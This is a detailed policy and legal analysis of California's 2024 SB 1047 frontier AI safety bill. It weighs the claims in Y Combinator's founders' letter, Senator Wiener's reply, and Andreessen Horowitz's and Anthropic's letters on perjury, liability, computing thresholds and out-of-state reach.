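# The Y Combinator letter against California's SB 1047 and Scott Wiener's reply

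## The bill, the founders' letter and the senator's reply

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train them to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers before release, and certify their compliance to the state every year. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat representing San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

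In June, while the bill was in the Assembly, the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC) and about 140 founders wrote to legislators opposing it. They warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software, and that AI companies would have reason to leave the state. On 1 July Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called both claims false. He was also replying to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had been campaigning separately against the bill. Much of the dispute was about what the bill would do, and the Assembly amended its text four times between 20 June and 22 August.

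### What the bill required

The bill placed duties on the "developer" of a "covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out the text that was current when the founders wrote. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computing used in training) and that computing cost more than $100 million. So was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, with at least 3×10^25 FLOP. The developer was whoever did the original training or fine-tuning on that scale.

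A "covered model derivative" was an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, or a copy modified using less computing power than the fine-tuning threshold. The bill required the original developer to plan for these derivatives too, including what a model might do after other people had altered it. The committee's staff, who favoured the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee safety after so much later modification.

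All of this was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that was already public did not count.

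Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", the bill's term for stopping a model's training and operation. Opponents called this a kill switch. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" (defined only as less than certainty) that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to specify the tests that would show this, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the developer had to send a copy of the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

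The bill required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited releasing the model or using it commercially. From 2028, release would also have required a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division.

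The obligations continued for as long as the model stayed in use. Each year the developer had to review its safeguards and send the Division a certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signing officer had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and the checks made before signing. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours.

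Enforcement belonged to the Attorney General, who could sue for penalties, damages and court orders, including an order to shut a model down. The Division had no power to prosecute. It would have reviewed certifications, issued guidance, charged fees and advised the Attorney General, under a five-member board with one seat for the open-source community. (Open-source models, in the bill's sense, are those that anyone may freely obtain, modify and pass on.)

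Committee staff thought these requirements "not onerous". The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the same committee that they were vague and perhaps technically infeasible. In his reply, Wiener summarised them as a safety evaluation before release plus "other basic safety precautions", and pointed out that no developer would need a licence. His summary is correct but generous. It omits the sworn yearly certification and the incident reports, and a rule against release without an accredited auditor's certificate is closer to a permission requirement than he suggests.

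### The founders' letter

Y Combinator (YC) invests in very young companies. Its investments have included Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, and by mid-2024 about half of the companies it supported worked on AI. Garry Tan is its chief executive and Luther Lowe its head of public policy. Its offices are in Wiener's district. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, which broke the story on Friday 21 June, says YC had not previously taken a public position on the bill. The committee's analysis from three days earlier does not list YC among the registered opponents.

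Lowe, speaking for YC, called the letter "grassroots" and told Politico that it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes YC as the author and the startups as signatories. Both accounts can be true if YC drafted the letter quickly and founders signed it quickly.

Politico named the letter's addressees as Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) adds Wiener himself. Politico reported more than 140 founders as signers, ITPro more than 140 companies, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) more than 130 founders. None of these outlets lists Tan as a personal signatory. This report relies on quotations from the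 letter in the press and in Wiener's reply.

The founders opened politely. They acknowledged the state's commitment to safe AI and thanked legislators for the amendments made so far, but said that their core concerns remained. ITPro reports four, in this order:

1. Liability. People who abuse a model should answer for the misuse, and its developers should not, according to the passage that Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes. Because of the perjury penalty, the founders went on, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".
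2. The computing threshold. AI was changing too fast for a fixed number to track risk. Companies outside California would escape the burden, so developers would have a strong incentive to move.
3. The kill switch, which they thought "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development".
4. Vagueness. The bill's terms would be "fodder for judges", and courts might stretch them to cover Google's search algorithm, social media recommendation systems or "even pedestrian software".

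The founders ended their letter by asking for a "more balanced approach", no more burdensome than the rules other technologies had faced. The published extracts contain no alternative wording for the bill.

It is not clear which version of the bill the founders had read. Wiener accepted the privacy committee's amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to a transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, and the amended text was printed on 20 June, the day before the letter became public. If Lowe's 48 hours are right, the founders could have read the new text. Their thanks for amendments are weak evidence that they did, since the legislature had already amended the bill six times before that week. The letter's contents do not settle the question either. The older version let a developer escape most duties by swearing, before training, that a model would lack hazardous capabilities,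 and the founders' claim about jail fits that sworn prediction rather well. But both versions also included the yearly certification, and Politico tied the jail claim to that.

The June text is still the fair one to judge them by, because it was the bill in print when the letter appeared. The choice of version matters most for the shutdown rule, which the June amendments rewrote. Both versions included the $100 million figure and the perjury penalty.

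### Wiener's reply

Wiener responded immediately, telling Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison" and describing the disagreement as a dispute among friends. His letter of 1 July is sharper. It spends a page defending the bill as "light touch", then addresses his opponents' claims under four numbered headings. The first three are each labelled a "false claim": that developers would go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, that the bill created new liability for startups, and that it would drive companies out of California. The fourth covers objections to the bill's reach over ordinary software, its vagueness, the threshold and the kill switch.

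Wiener rejects some objections less forcefully than others. On vagueness, he writes that the language of any bill can be improved and asks for suggestions. On the threshold, he says he understands the concern and thanks YC for raising it, then defends 10^26 FLOP as a clear way to exempt models already known to be safe enough. On at least those two points, the section under his letter's last heading contains less refutation than the letter's title suggests.

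Wiener was answering both YC and a16z, so some of the claims he rebuts never came from YC. According to Fortune (2024), a16z had published its own open letter a week earlier, arguing that the bill would stifle open-source development and investment. The two firms also made different claims about jail. a16z's *SB 1047*, the introduction to a podcast interview, warned that a developer could face jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state office. YC made the much broader claim that developers could face jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and this was the claim Wiener called "categorically false".

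The exact wording of one statement Wiener quoted is uncertain. He accused a16z of misleading startups by saying that the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability "on model developers". When a16z repeated the sentence a month later, it ended "on startups and their founders". Wiener complained that the sentence wrongly implied startups were covered, which fits the later wording better than the one he quoted.

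Wiener also complained that he was still waiting for both firms to send detailed proposals on how to change the bill or what to do about catastrophic risk instead. He says YC was among the first groups he approached in 2023 and that a16z joined the discussion later. His complaint is a fair criticism of how the firms lobbied, but it has no bearing on whether they had read the bill correctly.

### The dates, and a16z's answer

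The version history printed with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the dates of the amendments and final passage. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) gives the dates of the first Senate vote, the Judiciary Committee's vote and the veto.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
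| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee hearing; Wiener accepts its amendments |
| 20 June | Amended version in print (the June text) |
| 21 June | Politico reports the founders' letter |
| 1 July | Wiener replies to YC and a16z |
| 2 July | The Assembly Judiciary Committee passes the bill |
| 3 July | Amended version in print (the July text) |
| 2 August | a16z answers Wiener |
| 19 and 22 August | Two further amended versions |
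| 28 and 29 August | The Assembly, then the Senate, pass the bill |
| 3 September | Enrolled version (the final text) |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Wiener was therefore defending the June text, which changed two days later. A month later, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered him in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which cites the amended July text section by section. That text still had the Frontier Model Division, the computing thresholds and the certification under penalty of perjury, and it required developers to retain an outside auditor.

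Ramaswamy's letter is lawyerly and more careful than the founders' letter. Under seven headings, it argues that the bill would reach startups, deter innovation through criminal penalties, create new civil liability, hurt California's economy, leave key terms vague, impose an excessive shutdown duty and favour closed models over open ones. It also raises objections that do not appear in the published parts of the founders' letter, including that the Constitution bars a state from burdening interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit, which a16z thought was almost none in this case, and that the law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or mount large cyberattacks. The letter discloses that a16z had a stake in the outcome through its investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the certification rule and offered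 further talks, but it still sent no alternative text.

Within three weeks the Assembly had changed the bill again. The August changes abolished the Frontier Model Division, and under the final text developers would have sent their statements of compliance to the Attorney General. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to Newsom with serious concerns on 15 August. Four days later they acknowledged that the latest amendments had brought "additional flexibility and clarity", but they still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

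## Whether developers could be jailed or sued over misuse

The founders' first objection mixed criminal and civil liability. The criminal question was whether the sworn certification meant that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as the founders wrote. The civil question was whether the company that trains a model should pay when somebody else does harm with it. The bill's text gives the founders very little support on jail and a good deal more on lawsuits.

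### What the officer would have sworn to

A developer had to file a certification within 30 days of a model's first release, as well as every year. The clause on yearly certification is almost the same in the California Legislature's June committee analysis and July text. The senior officer had to describe the harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", report the result of the pre-release assessment, and name any outside parties relied on to check compliance.

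Some of what a company certifies is fact, such as whether it ran a test. The damage others might do with a model can only be forecast, and the founders' claim that developers could be jailed depends on treating a bad forecast as perjury.

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, people commit perjury if, under oath or penalty of perjury, they willfully state as true a material matter they know to be false. Section 126 sets the punishment at two, three or four years' imprisonment.

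Suppose an officer's staff test whether a new model is useful for cyberattacks. The model does badly, and she certifies that the risk of its enabling a major attack is small. Criminals later find a way of prompting it that her staff had not thought of, and they use it to black out a city. Her certification was wrong, and she failed to anticipate misuse in the sense the founders meant. But she did not commit perjury, because she believed what she signed. Her company might still be sued over the quality of its testing.

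An officer commits perjury if he hides his staff's report that the model gave working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, then certifies that the assessment found no such ability. This is true even if nobody ever misuses the model.

A harder case, between these two, is an officer who flatly certified compliance without opening the test reports. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so that officer could be in legal trouble without having set out to deceive anyone. An honest officer could avoid this, since the certification left room to state doubts about the risks and to say how thorough the checks had been.

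### The argument over perjury

Wiener replied to the founders that perjury is "an intentional lie", whether on a tax return or a driver's licence application. He wrote that it does not include good-faith mistakes or incorrect predictions about a model or the harms that result from it. He is right about the claim as the founders worded it, but he goes too far when he adds that the criminal exposure "simply does not exist in the bill". In the next paragraph he accepts that people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability, and section 125 could also apply to some careless signers.

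The claim that developers could be jailed also fails under the version of the bill that preceded the June text. That version seems to support the founders more because it included a sworn prediction about an untrained model, but it excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary requirements.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in August. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but said that California's test is willfulness, meaning a willingness to do the act, together with knowledge of the facts. Its main objection was that what officers would have to swear to was imprecise. They would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood".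 The firm argued that fear of prosecution would discourage development.

The bill's wording does not support the phrase about likelihood. Officers had to describe only the harms a model might "reasonably" cause, and a prosecutor would still have had to prove a false statement and the officer's state of mind. But people can fear a prosecution that would probably fail, and a cautious officer might well have wanted legal advice before signing.

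The firm's prediction about those lawyers is more persuasive. a16z argued that they would tell clients to list every risk they could think of, and that the filings would then lose their value to readers. It cited a 2021 study of financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study is only suggestive, because state officials reading a handful of AI safety filings are in a different position from financial analysts. Padded filings are a reason to think the certification would have been a poor tool, but they have no bearing on whether anyone would go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse.

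a16z also got the timing wrong. It complained that developers had never before had to certify risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". Under the July text, which the firm was citing, the first certification could wait until 30 days after release. The safety protocol had to reach the state before training began, but nobody had to swear to it.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, agrees with Wiener on what perjury means and counts the founders' claim as a misrepresentation of the bill. It says prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. In its view, the phrase "under penalty of perjury" mostly serves to impress on people that they must tell the truth. It also mentions some critics' warning that an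 ambitious prosecutor could have used the provision against developers. The commentary gives no figures for charges or convictions, and their rarity might not reassure an officer who has to sign.

Wiener dropped the perjury penalty in August (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). Anthropic, an AI company that expected the bill to cover its models, had asked for this change in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) listed it among its "minor changes", though the founders had put jail under their first heading.

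The "statement of compliance" in the California Legislature's final text kept much the same contents and the same senior signatory, but did not mention perjury. Brookings says California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government took its place, and doubts that the change would have made much difference.

### Who should answer for misuse

The founders believed that abusers, not developers, should answer for misuse. This is a view about what the law should be, so the text of the bill cannot disprove it. The California Chamber of Commerce also held this view, arguing that liability should rest "with the user who intended to do harm" because a developer could not foresee every use, let alone block it. The California Legislature's June analysis reproduces the Chamber's argument.

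Anthropic gave a good answer to this in the July letter in which it declined to support the bill as drafted. It wrote that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer, however, can in principle train its model to avoid destructive uses, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This argument depends on how well such training works, and the founders could fairly have pressed that point.

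Their complaint was partly accurate about the bill. A developer would have had duties concerning harm done by other people, because "critical harm" included harm that a model merely "enabled". But those duties applied only to covered models, and only to unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. The bill also left other laws in force, so anyone who misused a model remained fully liable. In August the Assembly narrowed the definition of critical harm to harm that a model caused or "materially enabled".

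### Suing before any harm

Wiener told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue the developer of a covered model "if and only if" it had failed to perform a safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk, and "if a catastrophe then occurs". This was not true of the version of the bill in print on 1 July.

The June text allowed the Attorney General to sue anyone who was violating the act. A missing certification or a late incident report would have counted as a violation, as would a neglected safety test. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose a civil penalty even if the violation caused no harm. It could issue an injunction or order a model deleted only in response to death, bodily harm, property damage, theft or an imminent risk to public safety, but even those conditions fall well short of a catastrophe.

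The June text put shutdown orders in a separate paragraph, where the harm restriction did not apply, but until 2026 a court could order a shutdown only if the model posed an imminent threat. The California Legislature's June analysis describes the restriction as also covering shutdown orders and damages, which does not match the printed bill. But even the analysis lists the civil penalty separately, with no harm requirement.

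At the June hearing Wiener had agreed to rework the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so he may have been thinking of changes still to come. The July text, printed two days after his letter, does not rescue his statement. It brought shutdown orders under the harm restriction and left penalties outside it. Anthropic read it the same way, complaining that the state could sue "for large penalties, even if no actual harm has occurred". Wiener was right that only the Attorney General could enforce the safety duties. (The July text also let the Labor Commissioner enforce some of the whistleblower rules.)

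The penalty could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model with $100 million of computing:

- First violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million.
- Each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million.
- Three violations in all: $10 million + $30 million + $30 million = $70 million.

Because of the bill's $100 million threshold, the developer of any newly trained covered model would have faced maximum penalties at least this high. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million, though courts could have awarded less. The enforcement section does not define where one violation ends and the next begins, which would have mattered a great deal with penalties this large.

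### What Anthropic asked for, and what August changed

Anthropic objected to this part of the bill far more strongly than to the perjury clause. It argued that AI safety was too young a science for the state to enforce detailed standards before anything had gone wrong, and cited its own experience. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting an internal safety policy, but the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

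Anthropic proposed focusing on liability for actual catastrophes. Before any harm occurred, it wanted enforcement only where a developer failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in lighter enforcement, but it was also one of the few organisations that had tried to run a policy of this kind.

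The final text restricted penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. It also removed the earlier restriction on injunctions. The table shows when the Attorney General could obtain each remedy. In it, "harm" means any of the kinds listed above, even if not catastrophic.

| Remedy | June text | July text | Final text |
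|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty of up to 10%, then 30% | Any violation from 2026 | Any violation from 2026 | Harm or imminent risk, from 2026 |
| Injunction | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | Any violation |
| Order to delete a model | Harm or imminent risk | Harm or imminent risk | Not listed separately |
| Order for a full shutdown | Any violation; imminent threat needed until 2026 | Harm or imminent risk | Not listed separately |

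The Brookings commentary misses the change to injunctions, saying that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The final text set a lower threshold than critical harm for penalties and no harm threshold for injunctions. Anthropic (2024) was more accurate in its 21 August letter to Newsom, which said the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm and called this "a vector for overreach". Wiener's "if and only if" was therefore still wrong in September, though much less so than when he wrote it.

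Anthropic judged the amended bill "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. On penalties, the amendments gave developers more than Anthropic had requested. A company that lied about its protocol, or never wrote one, would have owed no percentage penalty unless the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk. Brookings attributes this narrowing to Anthropic's request and thinks it significantly weakened the protection the bill offered. The figures partly support that criticism. The maximum penalty for a first violation on a $100 million model was $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage used to define critical harm. After the August amendments, deterrence would have depended heavily on the separate power to recover damages.

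### Existing liability

Wiener also argued that developers of every size can already be sued. Under existing tort law in California and most if not all other states, he wrote, any injured party can bring a claim if a model causes or contributes to harm. Andreessen Horowitz replied that this liability is limited because contracts govern most software use. It quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on a rule barring "claims in negligence for pure economic loss in deference to a contract".

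Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, so the economic-loss rule does not bar claims for death or bodily injury. a16z's argument therefore fails for the mass casualties the bill was chiefly meant to prevent. Most victims of a weapons attack would have no contract with the developer anyway. The rule matters more for cyberattacks, where much of the damage might be lost business. In 2019 the same court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover income they lost because of it, even though their claims did not arise from a contract with the gas company.

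Wiener's argument also has a gap, since a developer that can be sued will not necessarily lose. A person suing in negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. When a criminal's deliberate act comes between the breach and the injury, much depends on whether the developer could have foreseen that act. Anthropic listed as a benefit of the bill that it "clarifies existing tort law to ensure" that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others. The need for clarification implies that existing law had not settled the question.

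a16z was on firmer ground when it pointed to the bill's new obligations and penalties. An ordinary negligence claim requires an injury, and in June and July the bill's penalties did not. The July text also voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to customers, so developers could not have used their contracts to escape it. Wiener called the new liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". It was narrower in who could sue, but broader in what they could sue over.

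The August amendments brought the bill closer to tort law by changing the standard developers had to meet. The June and July texts required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence. Brookings says this standard already applied to AI developers and has hundreds of years of precedent. Brookings expected the change to bring somewhat less rigour in safety and more legal certainty.

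A court could consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic's letter had asked for the quality of the protocol to count, but the June text already included similar factors in model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division was to draft and the courts could decline to adopt. The final bill itself listed these factors as "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with a better protocol than its competitors could still have lost in court.

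## Which companies and models the bill covered

The Y Combinator letter warned that courts might stretch the bill to cover Google's search algorithm and everyday software. Wiener replied that the bill did not apply to startups at all.

### Search engines and "pedestrian software"

The founders were right that the bill defined artificial intelligence broadly. The California Legislature's June and July texts both define it as any engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". A search engine that ranks web pages and a system that recommends films both fit this definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) uses Netflix's suggestions as its example of "predictive AI". Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the bill did not define "outputs", "influence"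 or "environments", and so might cover ordinary tools.

The developer of a newly trained model had safety duties only if the model met the bill's computing and cost thresholds as well as its definition of AI. The bill told courts to construe it liberally, but the thresholds were numbers, which left little room for interpretation. Even under a generous reading of "outputs," a spam filter would fall far below both thresholds.

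Wiener made the same argument based on the thresholds, and he was right that the founders' term, "frontier model", did not decide what the bill covered. He oversimplified when he said the bill did not use the term. Its title refers to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models", and it would have created a Frontier Model Division, but no duty depended on either name.

The founders could have made a better argument by pointing out that the bill made no exception for a model's purpose. If Google had spent $200 million, which it could afford, to train a ranking system with 2×10^26 FLOP, the bill would have covered that system. But the founders were writing about existing software, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP.

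Ordinary software could also contain a covered model. A scheduling app built on one would have included a derivative of that model, but the company that trained the model would still have had the safety duties, not the app's maker.

The bill had plenty of vague language, including "unreasonable risk", "reasonable assurance" and harms of "comparable severity". Judges would have had to interpret these phrases, and a laboratory above the thresholds had reason to worry about them. They affected how much a covered developer had to do, not which companies were covered. Most of California's technology industry would never have had to interpret them, though The Markup quotes the founders' warning that vague language could kill the industry.

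The cost test was also a little vague. Developers had to make a reasonable assessment of their computing costs at average cloud prices, and the bill did not say whether abandoned training runs counted. A company spending $95 million might have needed a lawyer to tell it whether the bill covered its model, though one spending $1 million would not.

### What the thresholds meant in money

The cost of reaching the thresholds depends on the speed and price of chips. Suppose one chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. The bill specified neither figure.

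- **New model:** 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours. At $2 each, that is about $139 million.
- **Fine-tuning a covered model:** 3×10^25 ÷ (4×10^14) = 7.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 20.8 million chip-hours. At $2 each, that is about $42 million.

At these prices, $100 million buys 7.2×10^25 FLOP, so a new model would reach the bill's cost threshold before its computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the price fell below $1.44 a chip-hour, the model would reach the computing threshold first. Many more companies could then afford to use 10^26 FLOP without being covered by the bill, because their models would cost less than $100 million.

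The bill's threshold was 10^26 FLOP for original training and 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Andreessen Horowitz missed this distinction when it called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. It noted that at least three models had already passed 3×10^25 FLOP, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, but those models had used their computing in original training, where the higher threshold applied.

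The firm also cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers starting from 3×10^25 would reach 10^26 in about ten months. The bill would therefore soon have covered some models, but their developers would have been spending more than $100 million on each.

a16z was right about fine-tuning. Wiener wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", and the firm answered that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". In June and July there was indeed no dollar minimum for fine-tuning. Wiener knew about this route, because he mentions "massive amounts of compute" spent on fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter.

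The omission made little difference at 2024 prices, when reaching the computing threshold already cost tens of millions of dollars. It would have mattered more as prices fell. If computing had dropped to a fifth of the assumed price, a company could have qualified as a developer under the bill by spending about $8 million on fine-tuning.

In August the Assembly added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes this as an exception for researchers working with open-source models, but the California Legislature's final text applies the condition to anyone fine-tuning any covered model.

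The table shows who would have counted as a developer, using the assumed prices except where it gives a lower one.

| What the company does | Computing cost | June and July texts | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model with just over 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | Developer | Developer |
| The same, at a fifth of the price | $28 million | Not a developer | Not a developer |
| Fine-tunes a covered model with just over 3×10^25 FLOP | $42 million | Developer | Developer |
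| The same, at a fifth of the price | $8 million | Developer | Not a developer |
| Fine-tunes a covered model with 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | Not a developer | Not a developer |
| Builds an app on a covered model without training it | None | Not a developer | Not a developer |

In the August amendment, the Assembly also added the $10 million condition to the definition of a derivative, probably by mistake. Read literally, the final text counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so that part of the definition excludes copies that were cheaper to fine-tune. This poor drafting supports the founders' general complaint about unclear language, although here it would have narrowed the bill.

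### What startups would have had to do

Andreessen Horowitz went much further, claiming that in practice "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. This confuses what counts as a derivative model with who is responsible for it. The bill set no minimum amount of modification for a derivative, but its safety duties applied to developers.

If a startup downloaded a covered model and spent $14,000 adapting it to answer questions about dental insurance, the result would be a derivative. The startup would have used one three-thousandth of the computing needed to reach the fine-tuning threshold, so it would not have to write a safety protocol or sign a certification. Responsibility would pass to the startup as a developer only if it crossed that threshold.

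The bill had no exemption for young or small companies, so Wiener's statement that "startups aren't covered" was not quite accurate as a matter of law. A startup that trained a big enough model would have had the same duties as Google. Still, his statement was a fair approximation for the very young companies that Y Combinator usually backs. a16z said that several of its companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That does not show that they "routinely" exceeded the threshold, as the firm also claimed, because the bill counted only the computing used to train a single model. A company can raise $100 million and spend it on salaries, data and a dozen smaller models.

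The bill would have imposed duties on some smaller companies that were not developers. Contractors working for a covered developer would have had to let their employees take safety concerns to the state, without punishing them for it. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. A startup renting an ordinary amount of computing power would not have triggered these checks.

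Startups would have found the bill's indirect effects harder to avoid. As a16z pointed out, a startup whose product depends on another developer's model could lose its business if a court ordered that model shut down. The developer might also raise prices to cover compliance costs, delay a release, or restrict what customers could do. None of this would have made the startup liable under the bill, but it could have cost the startup money. The founders would have had a stronger case if they had concentrated on these effects.

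The June and July texts might have helped such customers by requiring developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and by prohibiting unlawful discrimination over price or access. A startup could have used these rules to challenge a supplier that favoured larger rivals, though it might also have lost the chance to negotiate a discount. The Assembly removed the requirement before the final text.

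### Whether the thresholds were arbitrary

The founders argued that a fixed computing threshold would go out of date. This was one of their better points, and the bill's supporters partly agreed. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that models trained with 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in the European Union's AI Act, might one day be able to cause critical harm. They also thought that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, and that testing them could look pointless once developers were training models a thousand times larger.

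Staff considered the fine-tuning threshold the more serious problem. They cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which they estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore make a safe model dangerous, but responsibility would not move to whoever fine-tuned the model until they had used nearly a third as much computing as the original training.

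The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division reset both computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. The Division could not change the $100 million figure, which would only have risen with inflation. a16z wrongly said there were "no requirements or guardrails" on the Division's power to reset the thresholds. The Division had to follow technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. It also had to consider similar federal thresholds and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community.

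The cost test limited the Division further. At the assumed prices, lowering the threshold for new models below 7.2×10^25 FLOP would not have covered any more models, because any model trained with less compute would have cost less than $100 million. Until August, fine-tuning had no cost test, so the Division could have lowered that threshold to a level an ordinary startup might reach, and the committee's own analysis gave it a reason to do so. a16z's fear of a "shifting threshold" was reasonable here. The Legislature's final text gave the power to change the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a Board of Frontier Models, and added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that the agency could not change.

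### Leaving California

The founders claimed, "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and said this would give developers "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener called this inaccurate because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered if it kept doing business in California.

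The California Legislature's July text supports neither the founders nor Wiener. It defines a "developer" as a "person", which can mean almost any individual or nongovernmental organisation. Neither term's definition mentions a location, and the phrase "doing business in California" does not appear in the bill. The founders were wrong to say that the bill, as written, exempted developers outside California. Wiener may have intended the rule he described, but the bill did not contain it. He compared the bill with the state's data privacy laws, but the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly applies only to businesses that do business in the state.

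Andreessen Horowitz noticed the omission and argued that developers could escape the bill by moving out of California. The firm said courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature says otherwise. It cited a 2020 appeal in which the court refused to apply California labour law to a nonresident's work in other states, even though she sometimes worked in California.

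Whether the bill applied to an out-of-state company could depend on the activity, because it regulated several that might happen in different places. For example, a laboratory in Austin might train a covered model in Texas and sell access to customers in Los Angeles. A California court could probably apply the rule against releasing a dangerous model, since part of the release would take place in California. It is less clear that the court could enforce the duty to write a safety protocol before training, because the laboratory would do that work in Texas. The state's case would be weaker still if the laboratory refused all Californian customers.

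a16z's constitutional argument also sits awkwardly beside its argument about moving. If the bill stopped at the state border, it would put less of a burden on interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that the firm cited, the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law regulated pork *sold in California*. SB 1047 had no equivalent words, and adding them would have made Wiener's position much easier to defend.

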